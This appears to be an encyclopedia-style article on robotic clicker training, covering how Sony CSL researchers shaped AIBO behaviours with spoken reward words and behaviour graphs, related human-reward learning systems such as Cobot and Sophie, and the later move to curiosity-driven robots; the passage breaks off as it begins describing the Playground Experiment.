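# Robotic clicker training: how Sony CSL taught a robot dog with animal-training methods

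## Clicker training and the robot dog before 2001

Robotic clicker training teaches a robot new behaviors with a technique borrowed from dog trainers. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer developed it in 2001 and 2002 at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory (CSL) in Paris, with the ethologists Enikö Kubinyi and Ádám Miklósi in Budapest. They used Sony's robot dog, the AIBO. A person said "good" whenever the AIBO came closer to the intended behavior, said "Bravo" or patted its head when it performed the behavior, and then gave the behavior a name. Sony's first patent filing on the method dates from 30 April 2001, according to the European Patent Office's *autonomous robot* (2006).

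The work has a place in the history of artificial intelligence because the teacher only signaled approval, without writing code or demonstrating the behavior. Knox (2009) later distinguished this kind of teaching from showing a machine what to do and telling it what to do, and considered it the less explored approach. Chatbots now also learn partly from human ratings, but that similarity does not show whether the AIBO work influenced them.

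### How clicker training works

Clicker training is based on operant conditioning, which B. F. Skinner set out in 1938. In operant conditioning, the consequences of a behavior change how often an animal repeats it. A desirable consequence (reinforcement) makes the behavior more likely, and an undesirable one (punishment) makes it less likely.

The timing of a reward greatly affects how quickly an animal learns. Feng, Howell and Bennett (2016), in *How clicker training works*, cite a 1948 experiment in which rats learned to tell black from white. Rats that were rewarded immediately needed a median of 20 trials. With a five-second delay, the median rose to 580. When a signal came immediately and the reward five seconds later, the median was 155.

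A trainer whose dog is on the far side of a field can't reward it immediately, and the clicker is a way around this problem. It is a small plastic box with a metal strip that makes a short, sharp sound. Food is a primary reinforcer, which means it is rewarding in itself. The click is a secondary reinforcer, which means nothing to the dog until the trainer has paired it with food often enough. Trainers disagree about which reinforcers are primary. Westlund (2018) describes one camp that counts only the necessities of survival, which makes petting and praise secondary, and another that counts anything an animal finds reinforcing without prior conditioning. For the AIBO, the programmers simply made a pat on the head a primary reinforcer.

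Kaplan and Oudeyer describe four stages of clicker training in their patent, *Training of autonomous robots*. The trainer first "charges up" the clicker by clicking and then giving the animal a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the sound visibly excites the animal.

Next, the trainer gets the animal to perform the behavior, usually by shaping, which means reinforcing closer and closer approximations of it. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, for example, the trainer first clicks for every slight turn of the head to the right. Once the dog turns its head reliably, the trainer clicks only when its body starts to turn as well, and keeps raising the standard until the dog completes a full circle and gets the treat.

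The trainer adds the command word only at this point, saying it just before or just after the dog performs the behavior. Many owners instead repeat "sit" while they push the dog's rear to the floor. Kaplan and Oudeyer explain that this works badly because the dog has to attend to the word and the movement at once, and it often hears "sit" while it is still standing. In the last stage, testing, the trainer gives the command and rewards only the exact behavior.

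Many clicker trainers would object to the spinning example, because the dog hears a long run of clicks before it sees any food. A common rule among trainers is that food follows every click, even one made by mistake. Westlund notes that some trainers use secondary reinforcers as "keep-going" signals, which encourage an animal partway through a task. The AIBO's "good" was closer to a keep-going signal than to a strict clicker trainer's click.

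### From Skinner to the pet owner

Skinner introduced the method to the public in *Scientific American* in 1951. He recommended a sound because an animal can hear it from many places and distances. *Function matters*, a review of clicker research in the journal *PeerJ*, recounts that a reporter from *LOOK* magazine challenged Skinner the following year by bringing a Dalmatian to a student's apartment and asking him to make it run up the wall. Skinner had the dog jumping up the wall in 20 minutes, using a camera flash in place of a click.

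Keller and Marian Breland started a company, Animal Behavior Enterprises, in 1947 and made their living from operant conditioning. The behavioranalysishistory wiki's *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners* credits them with the first use of a clicker on dogs, a toy tin cricket. For decades, mostly professionals used the technique.

Karen Pryor, a dolphin trainer, did the most to change that. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) looks back on her 1969 report of animals that began to produce new behaviors spontaneously. Her book *Don't Shoot the Dog!* appeared in 1984. In the early 1990s, she and the trainer Gary Wilkes introduced clicker training to ordinary dog owners through a series of seminars, so its popularity was still fairly recent when Kaplan and Oudeyer came across it.

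### What a click does

Trainers call the click a secondary reinforcer, a marker or a bridge, and often use the terms interchangeably. Feng and colleagues distinguish them because each implies a different mechanism and a different prediction.

If the click works as a reinforcer, it has taken on some of the food's value and should strengthen a behavior even when no food comes. If it works as a marker, the sudden sound helps the animal remember what it was doing at that instant, which should happen even without any earlier pairing with food. If it works as a bridge, it fills the time between the act and the reward, so a signal that lasts through most of the delay should work better than a brief one.

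Laboratory evidence favors the view that a sound paired with food becomes a reinforcer itself, but the sound loses its value if it is no longer followed by food. Skinner gave four rats 60 pairings of a sound with food, then put a lever in the cage that produced only the sound. The rats pressed it eagerly at first, although it had never brought them food, but almost stopped within 30 to 50 trials. In a 2002 experiment by McCall and Burgin, horses pushed a flap more often for a familiar buzzer than control horses did, but only for the first half hour.

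The other two accounts, marking and bridging, fit the clicker less well, at least as experimenters understand the terms. *Function matters* points out that a laboratory marker is unexpected, follows wrong responses as well as right ones and has no connection with reward, whereas a trained dog expects the click, hears it only after a correct response and knows that food is coming. Bridging experiments favor long signals, but trainers want short ones. The review is also more skeptical than Feng and colleagues about reinforcement. It argues that nobody has yet shown the click to be a secondary reinforcer in practical training, which is hard to test when food follows every click.

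### Does it work better than food alone?

Pryor argued that a click speeds up learning. When Kaplan and Oudeyer adopted the method, that claim rested on trainers' experience. McCall and Burgin published the first controlled test in 2002, and the first one on dogs came a few years later.

In *Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time*, Smith and Davis (2007) taught 35 basenjis in their own homes to touch an orange traffic cone with their noses. Eighteen dogs heard a click and got a piece of sausage about a second later, while the other seventeen got only the sausage. The clicker group took about 52 trials to learn and the control group about 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.086). In a second phase, with food for every other touch on average, both groups needed about 26 trials. When the food stopped altogether, the clicker dogs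 still heard a click for every touch and carried on for about 41 trials, compared with 26 for the control dogs, which got nothing.

So the click seemed to keep a behavior going without helping the dogs learn it. Smith and Davis caution that both findings may have other explanations. Dogs in the control group may have watched the trainer's hand move toward the food bowl, which would have served as a kind of click. In the final phase, dogs that kept hearing clicks may have been slower to notice that the rules had changed.

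Other experiments had similar results for learning speed. *Function matters*, a review that searched for controlled comparisons up to May 2017, describes six, though it counts five. Only one found faster learning, in dwarf goats choosing shapes on a touch screen. Those goats also heard a separate tone after each mistake, which may account for their lead. The review cautions that most of the experiments taught something simple and delivered the food almost at once, whereas trainers value the clicker most when food is delayed.

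Prior training could also have blurred the results, so Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, tested about 250 shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks in three experiments. Some puppies got food alone, some heard the nonsense word "chee" before the food, and some heard a click before it. In the first experiment, the puppies had to sit for increasingly long periods. Those that got food alone did better than those that heard the word, and the clicker group fell in between, not reliably different from either. In the other two experiments, where puppies had to touch a cone from increasing distances or pick out particular wooden blocks, the three groups did equally well.

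Miklósi later helped to compare clicker training with another method, "Do as I do", in which a dog first learns to copy a person on the command "Do it!" and the owner then demonstrates the action to be learned. In *Social learning in dog training*, Fugazza and Miklósi (2015) gave 38 owners and their dogs half an hour to reach five correct performances in a row. Of the pairs learning to open a sliding door, 19 of 20 succeeded with "Do as I do" and 12 of 18 with the clicker. For jumping in the air, 14 of 20 and 7 of 18 succeeded, a difference that is not statistically significant in groups this small. The difference was clearest a day later, when owners gave the new command in a different place from where they had taught it, and 11 of 14 "Do as I do" dogs responded, compared with 1 of 11 clicker dogs. Owners used the method they already knew rather than one assigned at random, but those in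 the clicker group were professional trainers, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the poorer results.

These findings matter less for a robot because a dog has to work out what a click means, while a programmer can decide beforehand what a robot will do when it hears "good". For the same reason, the popularity of clicker training among dog owners is no evidence that it suits machines.

### The AIBO and its naming lessons

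Sony launched the AIBO in 1999. It walked on four legs and had a camera and two microphones. In *AIBO's first words*, Steels and Kaplan report that it had more than a thousand behaviors. It was also autonomous. Its internal drives and what it sensed around it determined what it did next, and a lesson could fail because the AIBO was in a "lethargical" mood. In their patent, Kaplan and Oudeyer compare such robots to wild animals and suggest that much of an owner's pleasure would come from taming one.

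That pleasure had commercial value. In an interview with Asaro (2011), *Oral-History:Frederic Kaplan*, Kaplan recalled that the AIBO charmed people at first sight, but that it was hard to keep them interested for months or years. The researchers hoped that letting owners teach the robot would help. They reasoned that while most people would happily trade an old stereo for a new one, an owner who had raised an AIBO would turn down a newer model because of the history they shared with the old one.

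In the first lessons, Kaplan and his colleagues held up a ball or a plastic cucumber, repeated its name, and later asked the robot what it saw. The robot mixed the objects up. They had to show it each object again in different light and against different backgrounds, day after day, until interns took over. The recorded data showed part of the reason for the robot's mistakes. When it heard "ball", it had often been looking at something else, such as a wall, and no statistical method could learn the word from examples like that.

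Researchers call the missing element shared attention. A parent who names a cow for a child first makes sure that both of them are looking at it. Steels and Kaplan list the abilities a robot would need to share attention, including noticing a person, following the person's gaze and showing what it is looking at itself. They tried to teach the AIBO names for three toys under different conditions, and argue that only close interaction with a person gave it categories it could use in communication. Kaplan and Oudeyer later tried a different approach, with robots that choose for themselves what is worth learning.

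Clicker training was an attempt to borrow a solution from animal trainers, who also have to direct the attention of a creature with its own interests and teach it complicated behaviors without being able to explain them. In the patent, Kaplan and Oudeyer reviewed the trainers' other methods and found drawbacks in each. Pushing the body into position suits a passive machine, but the AIBO was never still. Luring it with a toy could work, since the commercial model was drawn to red objects, but only for simple movements. They built a prototype for capturing, in which the trainer waits for the robot to sit on its own and then says "sit", but the wait was too long when the robot had a large repertoire.

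They also had doubts about imitation, saying that trainers had made it work only with primates, whales and dolphins. Miklósi's later results with dogs fit poorly with that claim. He and Kubinyi came to the project from animal research. According to Discover's *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?*, Miklósi saw possible uses for the AIBO in his research on dogs, and the two of them contacted Kaplan.

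### Two precedents

Others had already applied animal-training methods to machines. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, built a computer model of shaping and ran it on a mobile robot. The robot started with innate behaviors, each a sequence of actions plus the conditions that triggered it. A trainer's well-timed reinforcement then changed the strength or direction of an action until a new behavior emerged. In Saksida and Touretzky (1997), *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, the robot is Amelia, a wheeled machine with a gripper and a color camera, and all of its tasks developed from a single innate behavior, pursuing objects.

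Three years later, Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000) used the clicker itself to train a computer character. *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters* describes Sydney, a virtual dog that people could train on a screen. According to Yoon's MIT thesis, *Affective synthetic characters*, the trainer's tools included voice commands, the sound of a clicker, a box of dog biscuits and a training stick. Yoon and colleagues argued that a character that learns without regard to its own desires stops seeming alive. This was one reason they chose pet training, and Sony's designers would have recognized it.

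## How the AIBO was trained, 2001 to 2002

Kaplan, Oudeyer, Kubinyi and Miklósi presented their method in a workshop paper in 2001. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) then published *Robotic clicker training* in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (volume 38, pages 197–206). Kaplan and Oudeyer also applied for patents without their Hungarian colleagues, first in Europe and a year later in the United States. The US patent belongs to Sony France and is dated 6 July 2004. Google Patents now lists it as expired. The European Patent Office granted the European patent on 29 March 2006.

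The US patent describes the whole procedure, from choosing the reward words to the final test. But inventors can patent things they have never built, and some of the details in this patent are only suggestions.

### Why they chose shaping

In everyday use, an AIBO often chased and kicked a ball but almost never performed its special dances and gymnastic moves. Kaplan and Oudeyer wanted owners to be able to teach it to perform these rare actions on command. In the patent, they compare five techniques that animal trainers use and consider whether each can teach unusual actions and sequences of actions.

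| Technique | Sequences of actions | Unusual actions | Use with animals | Use with autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling (moving the body by hand) | No | Difficult | Seldom used | Difficult |
| Luring (leading with a toy or treat) | Difficult | Difficult | Good for simple actions | Seldom used |
| Capturing | No | No | Good | Good |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes | Seldom used | Difficult |
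| Shaping | Yes | Yes | Very good | Not used yet |

Only imitation and shaping could do both, and imitation needed more computing power than the robots of the time could easily supply, which left shaping. Modeling did not look promising either, because although a robot could be programmed to sit when it sensed a push on its back, Kaplan and Oudeyer saw no easy way to get from static positions to complex movements.

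The "good" for capturing seems generous, because Kaplan and Oudeyer's capturing prototype performed its behaviors at random and trainers had to wait too long. "Not used yet" is wrong for shaping in general, because Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky had shaped a mobile robot's behavior in 1997. The patent does not cite their work. Elsewhere in the patent, Kaplan and Oudeyer make the narrower claim that they believed they were the first to base a robot-training technique on this kind of method. They acknowledge that Yoon and colleagues had already tried clicker training on an on-screen character.

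### "Good" and "Bravo"

A robot doesn't need food, so its designers have to decide what will count as a reward. Kaplan and Oudeyer considered using the AIBO's own drives, which would have made recharging the battery a natural primary reinforcer. They judged this impractical and chose a pat on the head, which a pressure sensor detected, and the word "Bravo", which is easy to distinguish from other words.

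The secondary reinforcer could be almost anything the robot could detect, even a particular object in front of its camera, as long as the trainer could present it quickly. Kaplan and Oudeyer used the word "good", but thought that owners would find it more satisfying to choose their own signal. A robot could also learn several signals.

The trainer can teach the robot this signal in two ways. The first copies how dog trainers teach a dog to associate a clicker with a reward. The trainer says "good" and then gives a pat or a "Bravo", preferably more than 30 times, and the robot's program registers "good" once it has come before the reward often enough to be statistically significant. As a shortcut, the trainer can press the robot's left front foot twice, and the robot registers the next signal it detects. In both cases, the robot acknowledges the new signal, for example by flashing its eyes,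 moving its tail or making a happy sound.

The shortcut works because the AIBO's response to "good" was already programmed. Even the 30 pairings only identified which sound should trigger it.

When the robot detected "good", it tried other behaviors close to the one it had just performed. When it detected "Bravo" or a pat on the head, it recorded what it had done and waited for a command word. The trainer had no signal for "no". If the trainer stayed silent, the robot tried something else.

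### Which behaviors are close to each other

For this to work, the program has to define which behaviors are close to each other. This is simple when a robot's behaviors are combinations of independent motor movements, because the trainer can say "good" whenever one of the right motors moves correctly. The AIBO's behaviors were complete actions, such as standing or kicking, so Kaplan and Oudeyer needed another measure of closeness and considered two.

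One approach was to describe every behavior by a list of features and treat each feature as a dimension of a space. Some features were physical, such as whether the robot started standing, sitting or lying down, which part of its body it used and whether it made a sound. Others described the behavior's purpose, such as moving, grasping or getting attention. Each behavior became a point in the space, and the distance between two points showed how similar the behaviors were. Waving and digging, for example, would be close together on the physical dimensions, since the AIBO did both with its left front leg while sitting, but they might be further apart on the dimensions of purpose.

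The other option was a behavior graph, a map of the robot's behaviors with a probability for each permitted transition between them. Some transitions were physically impossible for the AIBO, and others would have looked strange. A robot that jumped at random between unrelated behaviors would have seemed chaotic.

Describing the behaviors by their features was quicker once the designers had chosen the features, but they could not always predict how the robot would move from one behavior to the next. Kaplan and Oudeyer preferred a graph, which took longer to build but gave the designers more control, including over how often the rare behaviors came up.

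### Teaching the AIBO to dig

The main example is a rare behavior called DIG, in which the AIBO sits and scratches the ground with its left front paw while its head follows the movement. The lesson starts with the robot standing. It walks, then raises its left front leg to kick, and the trainer says nothing either time. When it sits down, the trainer says "good" for the first time, because digging requires a sitting position.

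The robot now tries behaviors that can follow sitting. It pushes with both front legs (PUSH), which the trainer ignores. Next it lifts its left front leg as if to wave (HELLO). Digging uses the same leg, so the trainer says "good" again. The robot tries several other movements with that leg until it digs, and the trainer says "Bravo!"

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the patent, but they give a sense of how much time this could save. Suppose an AIBO left to itself chooses to dig with a probability of 0.005. The average wait for a random event is one divided by its probability, so a trainer who just waits will see 1/0.005 = 200 behaviors on average before the robot digs. Now suppose the trainer guides the robot through SIT, HELLO and DIG, and the robot chooses the right step with a probability of 0.2 on each try. Each step takes 1/0.2 = 5 tries on average, so the three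 steps take 15. If each behavior lasts ten seconds, the wait falls from about 33 minutes to two and a half.

This assumes that each choice is independent of the previous ones, that the probabilities stay the same, that the trainer recognizes every useful step, and that a wrong try does not undo earlier progress. If every wrong try sent the robot back to the beginning, the same three steps would take an average of 155 tries. Most of the reduction in tries therefore comes from keeping the robot near the last useful behavior.

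Guidance doesn't save time when a behavior is already common. With these numbers, waiting for the robot to dig is quicker if it already digs more than once in every 15 behaviors.

### Naming the behavior and testing the name

Once the robot has dug and the trainer has said "Bravo", the trainer can immediately add a command, such as the word "dig" or a hand signal. Kaplan and Oudeyer recommend having the robot check that it has picked up the right word. A robot that can speak could repeat the word and ask for confirmation, while one that can't could blink its eyes and wait for the trainer to say the word again. If the two words match, the robot stores the command. If they don't, it might hang its head, which encourages the trainer to try again.

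The trainer said "good" when the robot sat and when it waved, but the robot cannot tell whether those actions were parts of the trick or only steps on the way to it. At first it therefore links the command to everything the trainer marked, the sequence SIT-HELLO-DIG. PUSH is left out because the trainer ignored it.

To find out how much of the sequence the command covers, the robot first performs all of it. If the trainer rewards it, the command will mean sit, wave and dig. If not, the robot keeps dropping steps until it gets a reward, and it may end up with DIG alone. In this example, the test takes at most three attempts. The same procedure can teach a single behavior or a routine, and the trainer doesn't have to tell the robot in advance which one to expect.

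### What happened when people tried it

Kaplan and Oudeyer asked several people to train an AIBO this way. A separate computer did the extra processing, including recognizing the trainer's words, and exchanged data with the robot by radio. The researchers thought the method needed little computing power and expected that a robot with a suitable processor could run it without the separate computer.

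People who had never trained a dog did not find the technique intuitive, but they seemed to understand and use it without difficulty. They generally treated it as a game. After teaching the robot to dig, they competed to teach it rarer and funnier behaviors. Many also discovered that once the robot knew "dig", they could give that command first and start the next lesson from there, which made it quicker to teach something even more unusual. These are impressions, since the patent gives no success rates or training times.

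### When the trainer and the graph disagree

Kaplan and Oudeyer acknowledge that the method depends on how well the behavior graph matches the trainer's sense of which behaviors are close to each other. The trainer never sees the graph and can only guess at it by watching the robot. Some transitions seem natural to everyone, but people see others very differently, especially those based on the purpose of a behavior.

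The digging lesson has an example of this. The trainer ignored the kick, even though the robot kicks and digs with the same left front leg. Another trainer might have said "good". Kaplan and Oudeyer point out that this would have worked too, if the trainer had then waited for the robot to sit and said "good" again. The graph happened to allow both routes. Where it doesn't, a trainer could say "good" at a moment that looks sensible and lead the robot to explore behaviors that don't bring it closer to the goal.

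The researchers suggest designing the graph so that its transitions look natural, perhaps by copying those of real animals, though they admit this is hard. Trainers could also combine the method with luring, as professional animal trainers do, so they don't have to wait for the robot to produce each step by itself.

The researchers prefer to let the graph change during training. The robot starts with a very large graph in which all transitions are about equally likely. Whenever the trainer says "good" after a transition, that transition becomes more likely, so over time the robot makes more of the transitions its owner likes. For example, if the robot waves while sitting and the trainer approves, it still goes on to explore the behaviors that can follow waving, but it also becomes more likely to wave the next time it sits.

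The patent gives no formula for the size of the increase. In the illustrative calculation, raising a step's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 would cut the average number of tries needed from 5 to 2.5. Under the patent's formal claims, the primary reinforcer can also raise a transition's probability, so "Bravo" could have the same effect as "good".

The drawback is that training starts slowly. If 50 behaviors could follow sitting and all were equally likely, a trainer would wait an average of 50 tries for the robot to wave for the first time. A fixed graph can avoid this because its designers decide beforehand which transitions are likely. It is also simpler and makes the robot more predictable. Kaplan and Oudeyer used a fixed graph in their preferred version of the method, although they called the changing graph "much more interesting".

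### What the robot learned

With a fixed graph, the robot learned which signal meant "good" and which behavior or sequence went with each command. If the graph could change, the robot also learned new transition probabilities, so training could affect what it did when nobody was giving it commands.

The AIBO's repertoire already included digging, dances and gymnastics. The trainer could find these behaviors, name them and string them together, but could not teach the robot new movements. The trainer could choose between HELLO and DIG but could not ask for a slightly deeper scratch, whereas someone teaching a dog to spin can hold out for a slightly bigger turn.

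The robot also had no reward model, which is a learned function that predicts how a person would rate a behavior. It could not infer that a trainer who approved of waving might also approve of another friendly gesture, so a person had to be there to judge every step.

Kaplan and Oudeyer acknowledged that, although owners would feel they were training the robot, it was more accurate to call this a kind of programming. Their first patent claim accordingly covers "a method of programming a robot to perform a desired behaviour".

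### Directing the robot's attention

Kaplan and Oudeyer also proposed using the method to teach the names of objects. Earlier attempts to teach names had gone badly because the AIBO was often looking at a wall when it heard "ball". The trainer would say "good" as the robot turned its camera closer and closer to the ball, "Bravo" when the camera pointed straight at it, and only then "ball".

A trainer may find it easier to judge the robot's progress here than in the digging lesson, because the direction of its head is visible and leaves less room for disagreement. But looking toward the ball during the lesson does not guarantee that the robot will recognize it later. The trials in the patent involved only actions, so they offer no evidence of how well the method worked for objects.

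## What followed at Sony and elsewhere, 2001 to 2006

### Evidence for the AIBO method

Kaplan and Oudeyer had only informal impressions of how well their method worked. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone discussed the method together with a clicker-trained animated dog from MIT. They credited both projects with new ways of teaching sequences of poses, but noted that neither team had evaluated its system with an explicit performance metric. They also thought it unclear whether the methods would work on more complex tasks.

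A fair test would have compared shaping with capturing, which Kaplan and Oudeyer had rejected as too slow. Half of a group of beginners could have guided the robot to a rare behavior by saying "good", while the other half waited for the same behavior to appear. The researchers could then have recorded how many people succeeded, how long they took, and how often the robot responded correctly to the command a day later. They could also have recorded every "good" that led the robot away from the goal, to see how often the trainers' judgments differed from the behavior graph.

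Sony could also have used a simpler method. Digging was already in the AIBO's repertoire, so owners could have picked it from a list on a computer screen and recorded a word for it, probably in less than a minute. Clicker training is slower, so its advantage would have to be that owners enjoyed it and grew attached to the robot. Someone would have had to follow owners for months to find out whether they did.

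At least part of the method seems to have reached customers. In *Getting back to basics*, an article for the trade newspaper EE Times, Yoshida and Johnson (2004) reported that the AIBO used basic clicker-training techniques and that the Paris lab had developed the software. They did not name a model or explain what an owner could do with the feature, and "basic" may mean something simpler than a guided search through a behavior graph. The article quotes Mario Tokoro, the founder of Sony's Computer Science Laboratories, on research that ends up in products, but he was speaking generally and did not mention this feature, so the claim rests on the two reporters.

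The Paris lab had only seven full-time researchers and mainly did basic research. Its director, Luc Steels, told Yoshida and Johnson that the lab's job was to grow apples and polish them, and that "you can't expect the trees to take their apples to market."

### The animated dog at MIT

The MIT system came from the group that had built Sydney, the virtual dog of 2000. In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (2002), Blumberg, Downie and colleagues described an autonomous animated dog that people could also train with a clicker. They cited the AIBO team's 2001 workshop paper, and the AIBO patent mentions Sydney, so the two groups knew of each other's work.

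The new dog learned through a simplified form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly chooses those that bring more reward. The programmer usually decides in advance which situations, or states, the program can distinguish and which actions it can take, so the program only has to learn which action brings the most reward in each state. A dog has a harder task, because nobody tells it which of the many sounds it hears are commands, and a trainer may want a movement it has never made before.

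Blumberg and colleagues had their dog discover useful states, useful actions and useful combinations of the two all at once, and they argued that solving these problems together made each one easier. Suppose a trainer says "roll", the dog rolls over, and a reward follows. The reward shows that rolling was worthwhile, and also that the sound just before it is worth recognizing. A program that sorted sounds without any rewards would have to treat a cough or a slamming door as just as important as "roll".

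The dog must still work out which earlier event earned the reward, a problem researchers call credit assignment. It may have turned, sat and barked in the few seconds before its treat. The MIT team reduced the problem by having the dog use regularities in its world and as much as possible of any signal from the trainer. Clicker training supplies both, since a good trainer clicks at the moment of the right action and gives the cue close to it. The program then has only a few recent events to choose from.

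The dog learned to recognize acoustic patterns and use them as cues for actions. It could also put together new actions from its "motion space", which is like a map where each point is a pose and each path is a movement from one pose to another. When the dog took a new path, the result was a new action, which the trainer could reward and name like any other. In this respect the MIT dog was more advanced than the AIBO, whose trainers could not create new movements. But its task was easier because it was animated and couldn't fall over or wear out a motor.

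### Cobot and its many teachers

Both dogs learned from one trainer at a time. In 2001, Charles Isbell and his colleagues presented Cobot, a software agent that learned from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Cobot took part in the community's social life on its own initiative, and users' rewards and punishments influenced what it did next. According to Knox and Stone, it used this feedback as the reward signal in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning program, without separately predicting what a person would approve of.

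Unlike the AIBO, a program with many teachers may have two users who want opposite things. If it adds up their rewards, it could settle on behavior that neither likes. Feedback may also change over time. Because of Cobot's history, later researchers expected people to get used to teaching and give less feedback. Knox and Stone cited Cobot as evidence that a person's standards are a "moving target". They suspected that trainers demand more as an agent improves, but had not tested this.

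If people do lose interest, their silence becomes hard to interpret, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied, bored or gone. The AIBO responded to silence by trying something else, which was reasonable in a short lesson with an attentive trainer. A robot that followed the same rule all day would treat its owner's absence as disapproval.

Peter Stone helped to create Cobot and later developed TAMER with Knox, so one person worked on both projects.

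### Baking a cake with Sophie

In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab examined how people with no training give rewards. For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, they asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video game. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt and brought an automatic penalty.

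Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a number, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. The number estimates how much reward will eventually follow from that action. After every action, the program updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

α is the learning rate (0.3 in the kitchen), and γ is the discount factor (0.75), which made later rewards count for less. "Best next Q" is the highest Q-value among the actions available in the new state.

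Suppose all the Q-values start at zero, and the trainer gives the maximum reward of 1 when Sophie adds flour to the bowl. The Q-value of that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie picks up the flour, the trainer does nothing, but the Q-value of picking it up still rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, because it leads to a state where a good action is available. Over many attempts, value spreads backward from the end of the recipe to the beginning.

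The trainers could not tell Sophie what to do. They used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The program treated these rewards like any others. Thomaz and colleagues had included the option to find out what people were trying to communicate.

Seventeen of the 18 people succeeded in teaching Sophie the task. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, many people also used them to suggest what to do next. Fifteen people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object Sophie had last used. Letting people click on an object may have encouraged this, since pointing at something is a natural way to ask for it.

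Q-learning cannot process such a reward as a hint. If the trainer rewards the bowl just after Sophie has turned toward the shelf, the program credits the turn. With a reward of 1, the Q-value of turning could rise by 0.3, while the Q-value of picking up the bowl would not change.

People also favored positive rewards, which made up 69.8% of the rewards they gave on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly. Some said in interviews that they expected Sophie to learn better from positive feedback. People may also have concluded that negative rewards had no effect, because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

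Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, partly because of the results with Cobot, but its rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. People gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and several said they gave more once they realized their feedback was helping. The two results need not conflict, because Sophie's trainers played a single game and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie did afterward, whereas nobody in LambdaMOO had such a clear reason to keep going.

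The researchers responded by separating the messages people had been trying to send through one channel. In the next version, the left mouse button still gave feedback, but the right button drew Sophie's attention to an object, and the program then tried to choose an action involving that object. In a second user study, this guidance significantly improved several measures of learning. The team also planned to have Sophie undo an action after negative feedback where possible, look back and forth between objects when unsure, and accept general encouragement separately from feedback on the task.

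Thomaz and colleagues listed the AIBO work among the systems that learn from human rewards, and criticized most such systems for treating a person's reward like any other signal from the environment. This criticism fits the AIBO less well than it fits Cobot, because the AIBO's trainer already had separate signals for guidance and success. Having no signal for disapproval would also have suited people who preferred to be positive. However, the trainer could not point to the next step in advance and had to wait for the robot to try it.

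### From trained robots to curious ones

Meanwhile, Kaplan and Oudeyer were moving away from rewards given by people. Clicker training was one way to direct the AIBO's attention, but Kaplan came to think that the deeper problem was motivation. Nothing motivated the robot to look at a ball unless somebody had programmed it to respond to balls.

In his interview with Asaro, Kaplan explained why he thought rewards from outside were too limited. A robot that learns only from treats and scoldings can never go beyond what its teacher chooses to shape, and it stops learning when the teacher leaves. The teacher also has trouble judging what is easy or hard for the robot to learn. Kaplan and Oudeyer therefore looked for a reward that the robot could generate itself. Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when a person does it for its own sake, as when a child rattles a toy.

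In an early version, described in *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, Kaplan and Oudeyer had an AIBO learn to control its own gaze. They objected that a designer normally has to write a new reward function for every new behavior, and wanted rewards that did not depend on any particular task. The robot detected only the brightest point in each camera image and the position of its own head, and tried to predict how both would change when it moved.

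Kaplan and Oudeyer first tested several rewards in a simulation with a moving light. When rewarded for keeping its head position steady, the simulated robot stopped moving its head. When rewarded for keeping the light steady in its view, it learned to follow the light. A third reward was for improvements in prediction. The robot quickly became good at predicting the results of its movements but kept trying new ones, because movements it could already predict no longer brought any reward.

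This last reward became the basis of their later work. In Kaplan and Oudeyer's *Intrinsically motivated machines*, one part of the program predicts what will happen after an action. A second part tracks the first part's errors and estimates where they are likely to fall fastest. The robot then chooses the activity with the greatest expected learning progress, meaning the largest drop in error.

The following numbers are invented, with 0 standing for perfect prediction and 1 for the largest possible error.

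| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Watching television static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Batting a hanging toy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

A robot that follows the learning-progress rule bats the toy, whereas it would stare at the wall if it looked for the smallest error, or at the static if it looked for the largest. As the robot gets better at predicting the toy, its error might fall only from 0.12 to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If it can still get a gain of 0.08 from the ball, it switches to the ball.

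Kaplan and Oudeyer's program sorted similar situations into groups and measured progress within each group. Otherwise, when a robot turned from the static to the wall, its error would fall from 0.90 to 0.02 and the program would record great progress, although the robot had learned nothing.

Kaplan and Oudeyer credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with one of the earliest curious machines, in 1991, before their own. They trace the underlying idea to psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s who thought that people prefer a moderate amount of novelty.

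### The Playground Experiment

To see what such a robot would do, the researchers put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with several toys. It could make sounds and move its front legs, neck and mouth. They placed an "adult" robot nearby, programmed to imitate those sounds under certain conditions. Each run lasted about half a day.

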